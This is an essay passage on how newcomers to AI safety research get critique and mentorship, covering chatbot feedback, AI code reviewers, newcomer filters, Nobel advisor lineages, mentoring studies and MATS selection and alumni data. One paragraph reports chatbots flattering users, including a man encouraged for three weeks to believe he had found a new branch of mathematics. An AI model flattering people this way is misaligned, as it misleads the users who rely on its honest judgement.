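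Checking an agent's work might be a better entry task than the old ones. One reviewer in the survey complained that AI writes large numbers of tests that miss critical cases while making the code look fully tested. A newcomer who learns to spot this learns which results to believe, which is more useful than knowing how to write a data loader. But people usually learn what a good test looks like by writing bad ones. Lave's apprentice tailors learned to sew before they learned to cut, while a beginner who starts by supervising an agent is in effect learning the later skill first.

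### Feedback from a model

A beginner with a language model doesn't have to wait for a volunteer. The model replies immediately and politely, and can explain the same thing repeatedly. It helps with unanswered questions, slow replies, rude replies, replies that are too advanced, poor English and shyness, which are all among the 13 social barriers that Steinmacher and colleagues identified. Robles and German add that it can help people understand unfamiliar code.

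Asking a model for critique can also save other people's time. A LessWrong commenter asked GPT-4.5 what a certain kind of alignment researcher would think of a draft, and reported that the post "is now much better and remains unpublished". If more people did this, volunteers would have fewer weak drafts to read. Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that models may eventually be good critics of research ideas too, but theirs needed special training, so a beginner can't assume that an ordinary chatbot has the same skill.

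The first objection is that chatbots flatter their users. Ginsparg told Singh that some bad submissions come from sincere people whom a chatbot has encouraged for too long, and mentioned a man who spent three weeks convinced that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics. An advisor or a blunt stranger in a chat channel might have stopped him on the first day. People who work alone are the most likely to need such a warning, and a model that agrees with them makes them less likely to ask anyone else.

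AI reviewers haven't clearly reduced maintainers' workload either. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used GitHub's 2025 introduction of an automated code reviewer as a natural experiment. Projects that adopted it got through human contributions faster, which is good for newcomers who do their own work. But they also received many more submissions at first, and maintainers had more to review. Human contributions later declined while bot contributions stayed high, and the bots' code took longer to review. Xu and colleagues conclude that the tool made reviewing more efficient but increased the overall burden.

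Private feedback has another drawback on a server that is public by default. Gurkenglas corrected nostalgebraist's charts publicly, so everyone who read the post could learn from the mistake. If a model corrects a draft in a private chat, lurkers see only the improved version, and no experienced person gets to know the author. Several studies in Steinmacher and colleagues' earlier review found that newcomers who had more contact with established members were more likely to become lasting contributors, although, according to the review, none of them showed which caused which.

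### Who the new filters keep out

The quickest way to sort 80 submissions is to look at who sent them. Suppose ten of the 24 serious newcomers have a university email address, but only two of the 56 others do. The four reviewers decide to read all 12 of those submissions first, which takes half their time, and then pick 12 of the remaining 68 at random. This raises the number of serious newcomers they reach from about 7 to about 12. However, while newcomers with a university address are certain to get a review, the chance for those without one falls from 30% to 18%, although their work is no worse.

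Institutional email addresses are a poor guide to who should get critique, because alumni and hospital staff have them and a chatbot will tell people to use one. Education may also be a poor guide, so a server that selects people by degree could turn away good prospects. One study in the 2014 review followed newcomers to KDE, a free desktop system, and found that practical programming experience was strongly associated with staying, but years of academic education were not.

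Other filters penalise people for being new. The Transformers project uses a bot that flags new GitHub accounts and accounts that copy unusually many projects in a day. Maintainers there also closed one pull request because the project doesn't allow AI for a first contribution. Across all 76 projects, maintainers cited the author's profile in 82 cases and said in 117 that the work looked AI-generated. Raskin and colleagues concede that some of it may have been ordinary beginners' work. They take some comfort that only 4% of authors protested, but a beginner just accused of cheating may well leave without arguing. In an older survey that Rahman and colleagues cite, about 30% of people whose contributions were rejected said the rejection had discouraged them.

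Singh suggests that arXiv consider asking all first-time authors for an endorsement from a co-author or colleague who can vouch for their reasoning, instead of relying on an email address. This is a better test, but a doctoral student can simply ask their advisor, while a newcomer on a Discord server has to find somebody who has followed their work for long enough. Months of visible work in a public channel could earn an endorsement, which makes open communities more valuable to people without credentials. It also makes the first reply more important, since few people keep working in public for months if nobody answers.

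The reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey mostly didn't want to close suspicious newcomers' work automatically. They preferred to see how the person behaved during review, for example whether they responded to comments. Asking somebody to explain one decision in their code takes a minute and doesn't require a degree, though a model can help write the answer. Faking understanding is harder when answering questions live, as at ML Collective's research jams, but only a few people can present in an hour.

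## What advisors pass on: evidence from scientific lineages and mentored safety programmes

Advisors who vouch for a student have usually spent years watching that student choose problems, run experiments and react to bad results. Hardly anyone on an open server sees that much of a newcomer's work. The case for having an advisor is that this long contact teaches judgement newcomers can't get from papers, code and occasional comments. Much of the evidence comes from advisor lineages, chains of researchers in which each trained the next.

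### Nobel laureates and their students

For *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman studied the careers of American scientists who won Nobel Prizes between 1907 and 1972, and interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States. Of 92 laureates, 48 had worked as students or junior assistants under another laureate. Eleven laureates had trained with the physicist Ernest Rutherford.

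The laureates told her that facts were the least important thing they had learned from these mentors. They put more weight on learning which problems mattered and how good a piece of work had to be.

Chariker, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for the same pattern on a larger scale in *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*. They took 57,831 scientists, 402 of them laureates, from a public database of doctoral students and advisors and counted the laureates among each person's academic relatives. To see what chance would produce, they reassigned the prizes at random 1,000 times. Real laureates had more laureates among both their academic ancestors and their academic descendants than other scientists did.

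The Intrinsic Perspective's *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people* reports an analysis in *Nature* that placed 702 of 736 laureates in one academic family. This figure is more dramatic but is weaker evidence, because most scientists are related if you trace enough links. In the database that Chariker and colleagues used, the largest connected group held 85% of the laureates, but also 71% of everybody else.

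Zuckerman's interviews suggest another explanation for the lineages. Most of the laureates had been choosy about their mentors and were later just as choosy about their students. If the best students and mentors choose each other, lineages of laureates will appear even if the mentors teach nothing.

Suppose that 1,000 students start doctorates and that their advisors make no difference to their chances of winning a Nobel Prize. Twenty talented students each have a 10% chance, and the other 980 each have a 0.1% chance. Famous advisors take 50 students, including 15 of the talented 20. On average, those 50 will win about 1.5 prizes and the other 950 about 1.4, so about half the winners will have had a famous advisor, much as in Zuckerman's sample.

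### Separating teaching from selection

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate mentors' skill from their ability to attract good students. They used records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017. For each mentor who later won a scientific prize, they found others who matched on 11 measures up to the year of the prize, including field, citations, number of students and university rank. They reasoned that mentors with equal reputations would attract equally good students. If the future prizewinner's students still did better, the likely cause was some skill that the other mentors lacked.

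They counted a prizewinner's students only if the students had graduated before the prize, so the prize could not have attracted them. The table compares these students with the students of the matched mentors. The ranges in the last column are calculated from Ma and colleagues' standard errors.

| Student's later success | Ratio before adjustment | Ratio after adjustment | Approximate 95% range |
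|---|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Elected to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Became a "superstar" (prize, Academy and top quarter for citations) | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

The adjusted figures are odds ratios, which are close to probability ratios when outcomes are this rare. The effect on prizes is fairly certain, but the other two effects could be close to zero.

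The adjustment may also have removed some real benefits of mentoring. It controls for the students' own citation impact, so if a mentor taught students to write better papers and those papers won them prizes, the estimate excludes part of that benefit.

Other problems make the estimate too high. Ma and colleagues assume that students could not see the future prizewinner's special skill, but the laureates whom Zuckerman interviewed had often picked a future laureate as their mentor before either had won anything. Ambitious students can ask around and may learn things about a mentor that citation counts don't reflect. Prizes also depend partly on nominations, and a mentor who has won a prize is well placed to nominate a former student. About three-quarters of the effect on election to the Academy came through the student first winning a prize.

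Ma and colleagues checked whether the two groups of students were equally able. The students' first jobs were at similarly ranked universities, and a sample of them had similar IQ scores. But for about ten years after graduating, the future prizewinners' students were cited less than the others (28 citations a year compared with 37), before overtaking them. Ma and colleagues argue that this early deficit makes their estimate conservative. It also suggests that the two groups differed from the start, perhaps because the future prizewinners' students were working on slower and harder problems. They may have learned to prefer such problems from their mentors, or chosen those mentors because they already preferred them.

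Students did worse when their mentor had more students, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that attention matters. They did better when they worked on different topics from their mentor and coauthored only a small share of their papers with that mentor. The coauthorship result is partly arithmetic, because anyone who publishes a lot after leaving a laboratory will end up with a small share of joint papers. Still, the result on topics suggests that good mentors pass on something students can use elsewhere. Mentors may not notice this. Ma and colleagues cite an older study of 62 productive mentors, who mostly named students with careers like their own as their most successful.

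In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly neuroscientists, who each had a doctoral mentor and then a postdoctoral one. They counted scientists as successful if they went on to train at least one student or postdoc, which 60% never did. They measured how similar two people's research was by comparing the wording of their abstracts, excluding joint papers. Scientists were more likely to succeed if their two mentors did dissimilar research and their own work resembled both.

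The trainee's odds of success also rose by 8.9% for each extra person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade. One extra person per decade would raise a 40% chance of success to about 42%, and five would raise it to about 50%.

Liénard and colleagues tested whether the trainees' own choices could explain these results, either because successful trainees moved up to a more prolific mentor or because they switched to a thriving subfield. Neither explained the pattern. But the simplest explanation, that prolific mentors get the strongest applicants, remains possible. The study's measure of success also depends partly on having a laboratory, which a well-funded mentor can help a trainee get without teaching them much.

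Learning from very different people has risks too. *A genealogical approach to academic success* covers more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields. Doctoral students with several supervisors did better than those with one, but having supervisors who thought differently from each other made students more likely to train many students later and also more likely to train none. A newcomer on a server may hear from a dozen people with different backgrounds, and must reconcile their advice without the years that Liénard's trainees spent with each mentor.

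### Lasers, sapphire and chat logs

Career statistics don't show what a mentor passes on. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this more directly in *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed laboratories trying to copy a new gas laser first built in Quebec. He recalls in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that everybody who tried to build one from written articles alone failed, ending up with something that looked like a laser but didn't work.

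The problem was the lead between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode. If the lead was too long, its inductance resisted the sudden rush of current the laser needed. Somebody working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. A visitor to a working laser would copy the metal frame that held the capacitor up beside the electrode, and so get the length right without having to know that it mattered.

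Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a slower case. For about 20 years, nobody in the West could match a Moscow group's measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. The Russians hung the crystal from a Chinese silk thread greased with pig fat, and their exact technique was hard to put into words. A Glasgow group succeeded after its members visited Moscow and a Russian visited them. The visits also led each side to trust the other. Even so, Collins thought that adding a little information to experimental reports would make results easier to reproduce.

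A live public project log adds far more than that, and in software it should close much of the gap. A laser builder would have needed a photograph or a lucky remark about the frame to get the lead right, but the equivalent detail in software is usually a line in a file, which a newcomer can copy without understanding it. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper, for instance, gave the wrong starting learning rate, but anyone who ran the team's configuration file got the right one.

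A log is less useful for learning judgement, because it shows the experiment somebody ran but probably not the ones they considered and rejected. A student working beside an advisor can notice when the advisor loses interest in a result and ask why. A newcomer on a server can also ask questions, but only about what people have posted.

Research on remote work gives this worry some support. Mabey (2015) cites a study of project partners which concluded that online contact complements meeting in person but does not replace it. According to Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, Brian Uzzi feared that remote work during the pandemic would harm students because tacit knowledge passes best face to face. Neither source covers open research servers, where much more of the work is in writing from the start. Nobody seems to have compared newcomers who read a project's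 full log with those who sat in the same room as its members.

### How a supervisor teaches taste

Neel Nanda, who has mentored many newcomers to interpretability, wrote in 2025 that research taste is mostly learned. His idea of taste includes knowing which odd results are worth pursuing and which part of a messy result to report. He compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network that performs badly at first and needs a lot of training data.

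In this comparison, doing projects alone is like reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and later receives a reward. The researcher makes hundreds of decisions, waits months, and gets one result that doesn't show which decisions were wrong. Working with a mentor is closer to supervised learning, in which each example comes with an answer. Nanda thinks mentorship may speed up learning more than anything else.

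Suppose a student wants to spend three months building a detector that reads a model's internal activity and reports when the model is lying. A good supervisor might respond in stages:

1. The supervisor asks the student to predict how well the detector will work, and what result would make them give up.
2. The supervisor predicts that it will score well on the student's examples for a dull reason, such as the lies being shorter than the true statements.
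3. The supervisor vetoes the three-month plan until the student has tried to tell the two groups apart by length alone.
4. The student runs this test in an afternoon, and both of them see whose prediction was better.

The student can apply the supervisor's reason to the next dataset, whereas a simple no would have ruled out only one project. Nanda advises people to predict their mentor's answer before asking, pay most attention to the answers that surprise them, and restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words until the mentor agrees they have it right.

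Most of the advantage comes from frequent feedback. A student who discusses one real decision a week with a supervisor gets about 50 answers a year, while somebody who works alone gets only the few that Chris Olah described. Even then, they may not know whether a project failed because the idea was bad or because they carried it out badly. Hoagy Cunningham's team had this problem in July 2023, when their features scored poorly and they suspected they had trained the dictionary badly. An experienced supervisor has seen enough failures of both kinds to make a decent guess.

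A supervisor's answers are only opinions, however. Wen and colleagues found that groups of five specialists picked the better of two research ideas only about half the time. If a supervisor is wrong about which problems are promising, a student who gets 50 answers a year will learn that mistake thoroughly. The supervisor in the example is more reliable here, because criticising the design of a test doesn't require predicting which research direction will succeed.

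Nanda similarly distinguishes between quick and slow feedback. People who debug code, read graphs or design experiments usually find out within minutes or days whether they got it right, so they improve at these skills faster. He recommends focusing on these skills first. He thinks beginners should expect to rely on mentors or established research directions for some time when choosing problems. The contributors to Pythia and the Tuned Lens did roughly this when they took up questions that Stella Biderman and others had already chosen.

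He doesn't think a mentor should prevent every failure. Many of the people he mentors start out too attached to flawed ideas and don't respond well to criticism, and seeing some of those ideas fail helps them a lot. Researchers tend to become confident in their intuitions well before the intuitions are any good. A supervisor who vetoes every doubtful project would save students time but leave their intuitions untested. Letting students fail at a two-week project is probably better than vetoing it or letting them lose a year to a project that fails.

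### MATS: a mentored route into safety research

MATS mainly advertises this kind of contact. Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, has written that producing a researcher often requires an apprenticeship, including "illegible knowledge transfer", with one of a scarce group of mentors. Fellows usually spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, though some work remotely. According to MATS, they typically settle on a project with their mentor in the first few weeks, write a research plan and present a poster at the end. Research managers check on them regularly and help with stalled projects. About 75% continue for another 6 to 12 months.

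Fellows also get things that a Discord server can't offer. For the programme starting in January 2027, MATS lists a stipend of $19,200, $24,000 of computing power, and free housing and food. In summer 2026 it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor, compared with SOAR's four places per mentor.

Very few applicants get in. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures for summer 2026:

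| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS accepted about a third of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone. It now uses language models for much of the early sorting, so mentors never read the work of most rejected applicants.

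MATS does not require a degree, but most of its fellows have had one or been working towards one. It reported that 48% of its 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 were studying for a degree, 17% had a master's as their highest qualification and 10% had a PhD. The rest, about a quarter, presumably had a bachelor's degree or none. MATS now describes its fellows as undergraduates with strong research potential, doctoral students and recent graduates, engineers and other professionals from industry, and people from government and policy.

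MATS has also tried to measure applicants' research taste before the programme starts. In *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. Mentors ranked 47% of those who scored in the top tier and 12% of those in the bottom tier. The scores had almost no correlation with the programme's general score for applicants, so the test was either measuring something different or adding noise. Mentors also seem to have known the results, in which case some of the agreement between scores and rankings is circular. The 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI on the test scored as well on average as the top tier, so a good written answer, like a polished post on a Discord server, can come from AI rather than the writer's own taste.

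Nobody yet knows whether this test predicts good research. There is reason to doubt it, because MATS's review of its selection process found that a coding test it had used for longer predicted who got in but had practically no relationship with how mentors later rated them. This may be partly because most of the people admitted had done well on the coding test, so their scores varied too little to explain much of the difference in ratings.

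MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how well everything MATS had recorded about applicants predicted mentors' ratings. This information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. These results are too limited to show whether what happens during the programme matters more than who gets in. Each cohort had fewer than 70 people in the analysis, the ratings were rough, and mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to rate them highly on everything. MATS had also turned away nearly all applicants, so the figures can't show how the rejected ones would have done.

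### What alumni figures can show

In late 2026, MATS reported that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 were working in AI alignment, transparency or security. It also counted more than 215 publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations. In the spring, MATS had reported 80% for people who finished before 2025, and said that 10% of its 527 alumni had co-founded active AI safety start-ups. The 75% figure includes more recent fellows, some of whom may still have been looking for work.

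These numbers are impressive, but MATS chose people who already wanted to work in the field and had good prospects of doing so. The example of the 1,000 doctoral students applies here too. A programme that admits one applicant in 18 could have very successful alumni even if it did nothing to help them.

In a survey in the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked 123 alumni how the programme had helped them. They mentioned increased skill most often (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS concludes in its write-up that alumni named skill less often than connections and credentials, which is true only if the last three are added together, for a total of 75 mentions. So by the alumni's own account, much of the benefit was in being noticed and recommended.

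MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer its survey, and treats the results as an upper limit on the programme's effect. Respondents also can't know what they would have done otherwise. Someone who learned a great deal in 12 weeks with a mentor might have learned nearly as much in that time with a salary and a project of their own.

MATS could get better evidence from its own records. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 63 people who ended up on the waiting list. They were presumably nearly as promising as the people just above them who got offers. Comparing the two groups over a few years would give a much fairer estimate of what the programme adds, though a clear answer would take several cohorts.

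### The costs of lineages

A student with one advisor depends heavily on that person for criticism, introductions and references. If they fall out, the student may lose all three at once, and nobody else may know their work well enough to recommend them. On a server, a newcomer who quarrels with one member can go to another.

The dependence can last well beyond training. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to the fields of eminent life scientists who died while still active. The number of articles by the scientists' collaborators fell sharply. Early deaths mostly come at unpredictable times, so this is better evidence of causation than a comparison of mentors who chose their own students.

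In a working paper, Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 eminent scientists who had died. After a scientist's death, the number of articles in the field by people who had never collaborated with them rose by 8.6% on average. These articles drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person was alive. Eminent scientists can therefore hold back good ideas without meaning to, even while they are training excellent students.

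Most of these outsiders were new to the field but brought knowledge from another. The result is a good argument for letting a physicist or a neuroscientist into interpretability, but it is little evidence about people who have never done research. The newcomers also came in only after a leading researcher died, which is unlikely to open up AI safety soon because most of its leading researchers are still early in their careers.

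Students can also inherit a research agenda without examining it. MATS fellows apply to "streams", each run by one or more mentors with a shared agenda, and then choose a project within it. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 40 of the 108 people (37%) who had accepted places for summer 2026 joined their first-choice stream. Another 50 joined a stream lower on their list, and the other 18 had not submitted a list. A fellow may therefore spend up to 15 months, including the extension, on an approach they had not especially wanted to pursue. They may come to like it, but the time they have already spent on it gives them a strong reason to.

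The choice of mentors narrows the range of agendas further. MATS says that for an earlier programme it asked advisors to rate prospective mentors and generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some who scored between 5 and 7, partly to offset its advisors' possible biases. This was a sensible precaution, but the same advisors' ratings still determined who fell in that range. An open server has no such committee, so anybody can propose an unpopular project there, though they may have to do it alone.

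The last drawback is that many people never get a good mentor. Novosad, Asher and colleagues (2024) estimate that the average Nobel laureate in science grew up in a household between the 87th and 90th percentiles for social and economic status. Access has improved since 1901, but remains very unequal. Zuckerman found that laureates' advantages also accumulated over their careers, so a good first position made the next one easier to get. Some of the difference between her laureates and their less successful contemporaries must come from chances the others never had.

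MATS tries to find people whom universities overlook, and paying its fellows removes one large obstacle, but its selection process still favours people with connections. A reference from an AI safety organisation predicted an applicant's success better than any other kind of reference. The scoring formula for the main research track also multiplied an applicant's research skills by 0.6 if their experience was far from the work they had applied to do. This penalty is understandable, because mentors know more about people close to their own field, but it works against the kind of outsider who did so well in Azoulay's study.

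An applicant with no contacts in the field can still show what they have done. MATS counts blog posts and open-source projects as evidence alongside publications, and a newcomer can produce both on an open server without permission.
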